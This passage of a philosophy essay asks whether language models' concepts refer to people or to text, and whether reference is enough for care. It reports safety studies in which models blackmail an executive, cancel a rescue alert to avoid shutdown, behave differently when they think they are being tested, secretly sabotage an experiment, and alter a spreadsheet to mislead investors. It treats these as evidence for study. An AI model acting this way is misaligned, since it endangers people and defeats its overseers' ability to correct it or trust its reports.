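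Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They pushed two models' internal states for a city away from those that fitted its real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming its country. As Williams notes, Chen and colleagues scored models trained only to predict text by whether their answers were true, and they didn't try the alteration based on text statistics. So the experiment shows that the models used the states, but not whether the states were useful because they matched the real coordinates or because they matched the text statistics. A version about people could use patients whose charts routinely understate their pain.

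### The brain in a vat

Putnam gave the best-known example of a mind cut off from what it seems to be thinking about. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagined brains that have always floated in a vat while a computer feeds them the experiences of ordinary life. They seem to see trees, and they use the word "tree" much as people do. But the machinery came into existence by chance, and neither the brains nor anyone connected with it ever had contact with a tree. Putnam concluded that their word "tree" doesn't refer to trees. At most, it refers to tree-like images in their experience, or to whatever in the computer produces those images.

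A text-trained model also has only one source of input, but if there had never been any people, there would be no charts, no training text and no model, whereas the computer in Putnam's story would produce the same signals if there had never been any trees. Putnam's reason for denying that the brains refer to trees therefore doesn't apply to a model's concept of a person. A closer comparison is a vat whose programmers copied its trees from a real forest. It is much less obvious that the brains' word "tree" would fail to refer in that case.

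This difference removes an objection, but it doesn't establish that the concept refers to people. The concept could instead refer to text, a nearer link in the causal chain, just as the brains' word "tree" could refer to the computer's internal states.

In the same chapter, Putnam discussed a case much closer to a chatbot, a machine that converses in writing but has no senses. He accepted that the machine was causally connected to apples through the people who made it, but thought this connection was too weak for its words to refer to apples. His main reason was that the machine would still talk about apples in the same way if all the apples disappeared.

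A model with fixed weights and no source of news would keep talking about apples if apples ceased to exist, but so would a sailor on a long voyage. The sailor will find out on returning home, and developers can give a model the news by retraining it or letting it search the web. When the nurse types that Maria has gone home, the model can stop describing her as a patient on the ward. Putnam's objection is strongest against a model that never receives new text, and current chatbots receive it all the time.

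### What a sample of people is a sample of

Even if the concept refers to something at the far end of the chain, something must determine which thing it picks out there. Garson calls this the *vertical* problem, as opposed to the *horizontal* problem of distality. In 1987, Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discussed a version of it called the *qua problem*, after the Latin for "as". When someone introduces a word by pointing at some tigers, they are also pointing at mammals and animals. Devitt and Sterelny answered that whoever introduces the word must already think of the tigers in some general way, for example as a kind of animal.

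Ostertag raised this difficulty for the history of words such as "water". The intentions of earlier speakers may have settled it for the word "human", but a model's internal state has no earlier speakers to settle it. Training shaped that state on passages of text, and the people in those passages are also mammals, speakers, in many cases authors, and in some cases fictional characters.

Theories of perception disagree about which link to choose. A toad snaps at worms, but also at a strip of cardboard that is shaped and moves like one. Neander concluded that the toad's cells represent a small, elongated, moving thing, whether or not it is a worm. If an invented patient's case study activates a language model's concept as strongly as a real patient's does, the same reasoning suggests that the concept stands for a figure with human traits, real or not. Ruth Millikan, by contrast, holds that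 a frog's response to a fly represents *food*, because only the presence of food explains how snapping helped the frog's ancestors. On her approach, a model's concept could be about real people, but only if training kept it because it represented real people accurately, and predicting the next sentence of a novel doesn't require such accuracy.

Four cases help distinguish the candidates. The second column uses John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can reason and consider itself as itself.

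| | Is a living human being | Can reason and think of itself as itself | Converses in text | Appears as a figure in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock Holmes | No | Only in the stories | Only in the stories | Yes |
| A patient in a coma | Yes | Not at present | Not at present | Yes, in the chart |
| A chatbot persona | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| An infant who has never written | Yes | Not yet | No | Only if someone mentions the infant |

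If "human" is a paradigm term, it covers the patient and the infant and excludes Holmes and the persona. "Person" is less definite. Locke's definition might exclude the infant and perhaps include the persona, but the law usually treats both the infant and the patient as persons. So a model could have a clear concept of a human being and an unsettled concept of a person, as many people do.

Readers use their concept of a human being to imagine Sherlock Holmes, but it doesn't follow that their concept refers to characters. Likewise, a model's use of its concept of a person to continue a story about Holmes doesn't by itself show that the concept covers characters. That depends on whether the model applies the concept to Holmes only within the story. A model that describes Holmes's headaches in a story, but leaves him out when asked who lived in London in 1890, is treating him roughly as a reader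 does.

The other three cases are harder for a text-trained model. A concept formed around whoever is talking would cover the chatbot persona, which has a name, a manner and many published conversations, but not the infant or the patient in a coma. However, people also write a good deal about infants and coma patients, including that they are human, so a model has plenty of material to form a concept that includes them, even though they write nothing themselves.

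### Neither people nor text

A model's concept might not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest at the end of their blog post that if models have states with content, the content may be partly or fully "alien". The training that shaped those states was very unlike human life, so a model may track real features of the world "without carving things the way we do".

In a hypothetical example involving people, tracking anything that keeps up a consistent voice might help a language model predict text. This category would include Maria when she posts on a gardening forum, a novelist's narrator, a press office with one house style, and a chatbot persona. It could also divide Maria in two, because the woman on the forum and the woman in the chart write and appear so differently. Such a concept would be about something real, since consistent voices exist, but it would be about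 neither people nor documents.

This possibility is difficult to confirm because researchers name a model's internal states in human words, and they will probably label a state "people" if it mostly fires for people. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should explain what counts as an error and predict the effects of altering a state. By that standard, "consistent voice" is a better description of a state than "human being" if it better predicts the state's mistakes and what happens when the state is altered, even if it sounds odd.

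Rhee's referential profiles stay closer to human concepts. Someone who hears "Paris" may think of the Seine, a school trip or a news report. On Rhee's view, the word refers to Paris because these associations all lead to the city, and because speakers correct one another's mistakes. The associations make up the word's profile. Rhee rejects the view that reference is a line from one word to one thing, which he calls *referential atomism*. Much of a human profile comes from perception, memory and feeling, but a model can draw only on what people have put into words. Rhee therefore describes its reference as derivative and different from the human kind.

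Rhee's evidence comes from research on the internal workings of models. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge. Other researchers found "knowledge neurons" in a model called BERT. The activity of these neurons helps the model produce particular facts, such as the capital of France. Rhee stresses that different wordings can lead to the same fact.

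The bridge experiment shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, but not whether the pattern is about the bridge or about *discussion* of the bridge. Amplifying either kind of pattern would produce more discussion of the bridge. The results about different wordings are better evidence, because they resemble the constancy that helps a toad's cells represent a worm.

Profiles can be more or less complete, which is an advantage when the subject is people. A model could have a rich profile for human beings in general and a very thin one for Maria, consisting of one chart. But we still have to decide whether the concept refers to people or text, because a profile includes ways of correcting mistakes, and these depend on what counts as a mistake. When Maria's chart doesn't match Maria, the nurse treats the chart as wrong.

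### What would count as evidence

Cojocariu argues that no test purely in language can distinguish a grounded model from one that is just very good with language. This is a reasonable concern about tests that only ask a model questions, but researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal states and look at what its training rewarded.

Suppose a model has read a chart that describes Maria as comfortable. A nurse then adds that the chart belongs to the woman in bed five and that nobody has examined Maria yet. The state that represents Maria's comfort should change if it represents Maria's condition, but it should stay the same if it merely follows the words of the chart, which are still in the model's input.

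| Observation | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The state changes when the model learns that a chart is wrong or belongs to someone else | People, over any single text |
| In a model rewarded for checked facts, moving its states towards the facts helps more than moving them towards the usual wording | People |
| The state follows the usual wording even when the model has good evidence that the wording is false | Text |
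| The state responds alike to human writers, chatbot personas and narrators, but not to infants or silent patients | Neither, since it suggests a category such as "consistent voice" |

The first result would not rule out every textual candidate, because the nurse's correction is also text. One could say that the state represents everything the model has read about Maria, taken together, just as the majority state carried a full bit about the three notes together. If all three notes were wrong, a state about Maria and a state about the notes would be in the same condition. But only the state about Maria would be mistaken, and whether a state is mistaken in this way depends on what training selected it to do.

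## Whether referring to people is enough for caring about them

Suppose training has given a model a state about Maria herself, so that the state is mistaken whenever her notes are wrong. People who accept this can still disagree about how much it helps her. Some think reference is so easy to achieve that it guarantees nothing about how a model will behave. Others think it matters because it determines what the model would be wrong about if Maria suffered while her records showed no problem.

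### Four achievements that come apart

A system that can think about people does not necessarily notice or mind what happens to them. It can refer to a person without having true beliefs about them, have true beliefs about them without recognising them when they are present, and recognise them without being moved by how they fare.

A model can refer to Maria without having true beliefs about her. Suppose a clerk files another patient's notes under her name, and a model concludes that Maria is an eighty-year-old man with a broken hip. The model is wrong about Maria, much as Luke, the logic student in Mandelkern and Linzen's example, was wrong about Peano.

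A model can also have true beliefs about Maria but fail to recognise her. The pharmacist knows every drug she takes but would walk past her in the corridor. A model with her full record and a video feed of the ward might be no better at finding her than the octopus would be at finding a coconut. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a similar failure in beavers. They plug holes when they hear running water, but in some studies they ignored visible leaks that researchers had made silent. Teleosemantics would probably count the beavers' response as being about leaks, because stopping leaks is what made it useful. In the same way, a model's state could be about pain but respond only to the word "pain", so the model would miss a patient who suffers quietly.

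Recognition doesn't imply concern either. A camera with face recognition software could identify Maria as she collapsed at the hospital exit and only record the time. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gives a more disturbing example, in which AI models played an email agent at a fictional company. An executive called Kyle planned to replace the agent with one that had different goals. In one version, Kyle is trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels, and an automatic alert will bring help unless the agent cancels it. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94 of 100 runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. In one run, GPT-4.5 reasoned that stopping the rescue team was "essential to prevent Kyle's rescue". Anthropic excluded models that cancelled the alert in more than 1 per cent of runs when they had no conflict with Kyle, because those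 models might have misunderstood the situation.

Anthropic calls this scenario extremely contrived, and the models may have thought Kyle was a fictional character. But the scenario shows that a model can work out who is in danger and what would save him, and then use that information against him.

The four achievements don't form a strict order in which each requires all the earlier ones. Someone who gives money to a famine appeal may care about what happens to people they could never recognise and have many false beliefs about. But the donor must be able to refer to those people to care about them. So of the other three achievements, reference seems to be the one that caring most clearly requires.

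### An agent that runs a hospital's records

Suppose Maria's hospital puts an AI agent, a model that can act through software, in charge of its records and tells it to keep patients safe. The agent can correct a file, alert a nurse, or do both.

How the agent should follow the instruction depends on what its concept of a patient refers to. If the concept refers to people, the agent has to keep Maria and the others from harm. If it refers to files, a "safe patient" is a complete, undamaged file. If it refers to descriptions, a "safe patient" is a figure whose record describes someone doing well.

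| Situation | Concept of people | Concept of files | Concept of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typing error turns Maria's 10 mg dose of morphine into 100 mg | Correct the file and alert a nurse, who might give her the dose | Correct the file and alert a nurse, who might copy the error into other files | Correct the file and alert a nurse, who might otherwise have to record an overdose |
| A monitor shows that Maria's breathing is failing, but her chart describes her as comfortable | Alert a nurse | Add the reading to the chart | Discard the reading |
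| A teacher adds an invented patient in danger as an exercise for students | Do nothing, since nobody is in danger | Keep the exercise file complete | Rewrite the entry so that the invented patient recovers |

All three concepts recommend the same actions in the first situation, for different reasons. Most of a hospital's day is like this, because accurate files help nurses to look after patients, and patients who are well generate reassuring records. Watching the agent correct doses therefore can't tell us which concept it has. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

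P(people | behaviour) / P(files | behaviour) = [P(people) / P(files)] × [P(behaviour | people) / P(behaviour | files)]

If the observed behaviour is equally likely under both concepts, the last fraction is 1, and the odds don't change however long the hospital watches.

Only the unusual situations separate the concepts, and an inspector may not come across any. If one situation in a thousand is of this kind and the inspector checks a thousand at random, the chance of finding none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Bringing this below 5 per cent takes about 3,000 checks. Even then, an inspector who reads only the charts would miss the second situation, because an agent that discarded the reading would leave Maria's chart looking normal.

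Developers face the same difficulty when they train the agent. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines teaching a system to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the system's camera, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The developers want the system to learn about strawberries. But a convincing plastic strawberry would also get the person to press the button, and a little robot could run over and press it instead.

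Yudkowsky adds that concepts further along the causal chain fit the training data better. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The concept "whatever leads to a button press" fits this case better than any concept about strawberries. Likewise, suppose a supervisor trains the hospital agent by reading charts and marking patients as safe. Whenever a chart is wrong, the goal "described as safe" will fit the supervisor's marks better than the goal "safe".

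*Environmental goals* compares two remedies, using an apricot on a plate instead of the strawberry. Developers could train a system not to tamper with its reward signal, or try to make its goal about the apricot itself, which is a cause of what the camera shows. The remedies differ when somebody else does the tampering. If an intruder falsifies Maria's chart, an agent that has only learned not to tamper with charts has no reason to act, while an agent whose goal is about Maria still has a reason to alert a nurse.

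### Whether reference makes any difference

The sceptical argument starts from how little reference requires on an externalist account. A woodcutter who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms. If he promises to spare the elms, he may cut them down anyway because he thinks they are beeches.

A stronger version of the argument uses Twin Earth. If one copy of the hospital agent learned from texts on Earth and another from matching texts on Twin Earth, the copies would have identical weights, but their concepts would refer to different patients. If the two hospitals exchanged copies, every patient would receive the same treatment as before. Once someone knows an agent's weights and inputs, knowing what its concepts refer to doesn't help them predict what it will do.

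This is a good argument about prediction, and it would apply even if one copy's concept referred to people and the other's to files. A defender of reference can accept it, because their claim is about what counts as a mistake. Suppose the agent discards the monitor's reading and Maria suffers. If its concept refers to people, the agent has failed by its own concept. If its concept refers to descriptions, it has done what the instruction meant to it, and the fault lies in the goal its training produced.

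The difference affects how one would fix the agent. If it aims to protect people but trusted a wrong chart, telling it that the chart is out of date and Maria can't breathe should lead it to call a nurse. An agent that aims for reassuring descriptions could understand and believe the same message, then delete it. Giving that agent more facts about Maria would only make it better at hiding them, so it needs a different goal.

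But an agent can fail by its own concept without minding that it failed. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by the blogger anotherpanacea, makes a similar point about a lawyer called Lee, whose brief cited a nonexistent case, Matter of Bourguignon. Lee had to answer for the citation because lawyers have a duty to check their sources and a court can punish them if they don't. A chatbot that invents a citation isn't in that position. Its sentences can match the world or fail to, but only the people, tools and institutions around it can hold anyone to account. Similarly, the nurse who finds Maria struggling to breathe can report the failure, and the hospital can replace the agent, even if nothing in the agent registers that anything went wrong.

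The defender is right that reference supplies a standard for being correct about a person, but, as the sceptic says, that standard needn't influence behaviour. An agent can be wrong about Maria by the standard of its own concept and have no tendency to correct the error. Reference makes it possible for concern to be directed at her, but something else has to produce the concern.

### How models treat people they take to be real

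A model with a concept of people would have reason to respond to an invented patient differently from a model with a concept of descriptions, so how models treat people they believe to be real might be evidence of which concept they have. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's main scenario, in which the agent reads that Kyle is having an affair and that he will shut the agent down at 5 p.m. Anthropic wrote the other emails so that blackmail would seem to be the only way to stop him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs.

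In a variant, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. Over 500 runs, its written reasoning led to these results.

| What Claude Opus 4 concluded | Runs | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 107 (21.4%) | 59 (55.1% of these) |
| It was in an evaluation | 324 (64.8%) | 21 (6.5% of these) |

In the other 69 runs, the model reached no conclusion. The gap suggests that whether the model took the situation to be real or staged affected what it did. But this isn't evidence that it cared about real people. If it had cared what happened to Kyle, it should have been more reluctant to harm him when it took him to be real, and it was less reluctant.

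The result also has a serious confound, because a model that suspects a test will expect different consequences for itself as well as for Kyle. If the situation is real, blackmail might prevent the model's imminent shutdown, but in a test there may be no shutdown to prevent, and whoever designed the test will be reading the emails. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account in which the gap shows that models behave worse when they think nobody is watching. That explanation fits the figures just as well without mentioning Kyle.

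The model decided as it reasoned whether the situation was real or an evaluation, and Anthropic didn't assign it either belief. Whatever made the model more likely to blackmail in a particular run may therefore also have made it more likely to call the situation real. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its behaviour, and says it can't be sure what the gap in blackmail rates means.

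A better experiment would keep the model's own prospects fixed and vary only whether the patient seems real. Experimenters could tell the hospital agent in every run that inspectors will read its decisions and that nobody plans to replace it. In half of the runs, a patient in danger would appear to the agent to be a real person on the ward, and in the other half the patient would be openly fictional. If the agent called a nurse only for the patients who seemed real, that would be evidence that it was using a concept of people. It still wouldn't prove concern, because an agent acting only to get a good rating from the inspectors might do the same.

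Later work doesn't settle the matter. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it also describes new failures. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotages an experiment it objects to at a fictional AI project. It did this in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it suspected a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These results don't show the large gap seen in 2025, but 20 runs are too few to rule one out, and the sabotage targeted an experiment rather than a person like Kyle.

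Another of their scenarios resembles the choice between a file and a nurse. A fictional founder, Marcus, is closing his company and owes its investors a final payment. GPT-5.5, acting as an agent on his laptop, finds a spreadsheet entry showing that $35,000 went to Marcus personally. When Marcus calls the entry outdated and asks for a tidier file, the agent replaces it with a generic line about reserves. The change makes the spreadsheet add up but leaves the investors worse off. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors not to rely on the figures, even though Marcus had told it to take no further action.

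Both agents ran on the same model, which presumably had concepts of both spreadsheets and investors in each run. The runs differed in which consideration prevailed, and that depended on details such as how much evidence of fraud the model had come across.

### What writers on AI risk disagree about

Several writers on the dangers of advanced AI have asked what a model's learned concern would be directed at, and some treat this as close to a problem of reference. *The Pointers Problem* represents a human as a simplified agent and argues that "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult, it's the 'pointers' part". A person's preferences can be written as a function U(Z), where Z is a *latent variable*, which the person infers rather than observes directly. The nurse cares about Maria's pain (Z), and infers it from her groans and her chart (X). If a system learned the nurse's preferences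 as a function of X, a quiet patient and a reassuring chart would satisfy them, whether or not Maria was in pain. To share the nurse's preferences, the system needs something in its own model of the world that corresponds to Z. On this approach, a large part of the difficulty is whether a model has a concept that refers to people's pain.

*Constitutional AI Alignment* is much more optimistic. It holds that a model trained on trillions of tokens of human writing already understands human morality in all its subtlety. On this view, developers need only a "verbal pointer" to specify the right goal, meaning a fairly short text that picks out the relevant part of what the model has learned. This assumes that the model's concepts are about the right things.

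Even if language models' concepts of people do refer to real people, pointing a model to the right concept may not control what it does. Anthropic added plain instructions to the blackmail scenario, including "Do not jeopardize human safety" and an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. The remaining cases are hard to explain by supposing that the model didn't know whom the instructions were about.

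Yudkowsky and Soares think the main difficulty is motivation. In *If AIs are trained on human data…*, another page on the book's website, they agree that human data makes human concepts more prominent in a model. The model learns facts about words such as "love" and "kindness" because those facts help it predict text. They deny that the model will therefore pursue what people mean by those words. One reason they give is that the training data doesn't distinguish between the goal of being helpful and the goal of getting people to *say* that the model is helpful. A model could understand both goals and end up pursuing the second.

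*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that caring about people a little would probably not be enough, because an AI would have to care about us "in precisely the right way". It describes ways in which an AI might not, as illustrations and not predictions. Some concern whom the AI cares about, and others what it does for them.

| What the AI does | Where its concern goes wrong |
|---|---|
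| Counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms | Its concept covers the wrong creatures |
| Copies human brains into a simulation and leaves the copies alone | It may have the wrong beings in view, if a copy isn't the person |
| Grants every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction | It cares about the right people but has a poor idea of what is good for them |
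| Preserves people but edits them to suit its other preferences | It cares about the right people, but its other preferences distort the concern |

Better reference would prevent the first outcome and perhaps the second, but it would do nothing about the other two. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that people need not list every human value if they can get an AI to adopt a goal that "points at" humanity and at what people are trying to do. They think this is possible in principle, but not with current training methods.

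Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, challenged this pessimism in an online exchange with Soares. He defined kindness as respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist, and measured it by the share of resources that a powerful agent would spend on them. He argued that people have some of this kindness. When they care about cows, they care a little about actual cows getting what those cows want, not just about the world containing things shaped like cows. Caring about Maria differs from caring about a good description of a patient in the same way.

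Christiano estimated that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to this kind of concern. He saw no good reason to be nearly certain that an AI would devote less than a trillionth, especially since developers train models to imitate people who are known to be kind. Still, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent, and he accepted that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if training penalized kindness for long enough.

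Soares agreed that an AI might give people a good future if it spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in the right way. But he thought there were too many ways to respect a preference. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, for example, would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He thought the AI would probably be motivated by some other version of kindness, even if it could work out what we would want.

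Their disagreement is therefore mostly about motivation. Both assume that a powerful AI could refer to people and learn a great deal about them, but they disagree about how likely training is to produce any concern for those people, and how likely that concern is to take a form people would welcome. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between them on a related question, whether an AI with alien motives could still behave safely. It presents a more hopeful view than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but says that relying on such an AI would be extremely dangerous once it is smarter than people. A hospital agent might call the nurse every time because it liked to see alerts answered, and Maria would be safe as long as acting on that motive also served her interests.

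Another participant in the exchange with Christiano suggested that concepts such as "preference" and "agent" might not survive much reflection as an AI learned more. People once made offerings to the spirits that they thought made plants grow, and they stopped when they no longer believed in them. An AI might likewise abandon the concept of a person on which its kindness depended. An externalist can partly answer this by pointing out that people, unlike the spirits, exist. The word "water" went on referring to the same liquid after chemists radically revised their theory of it, and a concept of people could go on referring to people through an equally large change. But even if the AI's concept still referred to Maria, the AI could stop caring about her.
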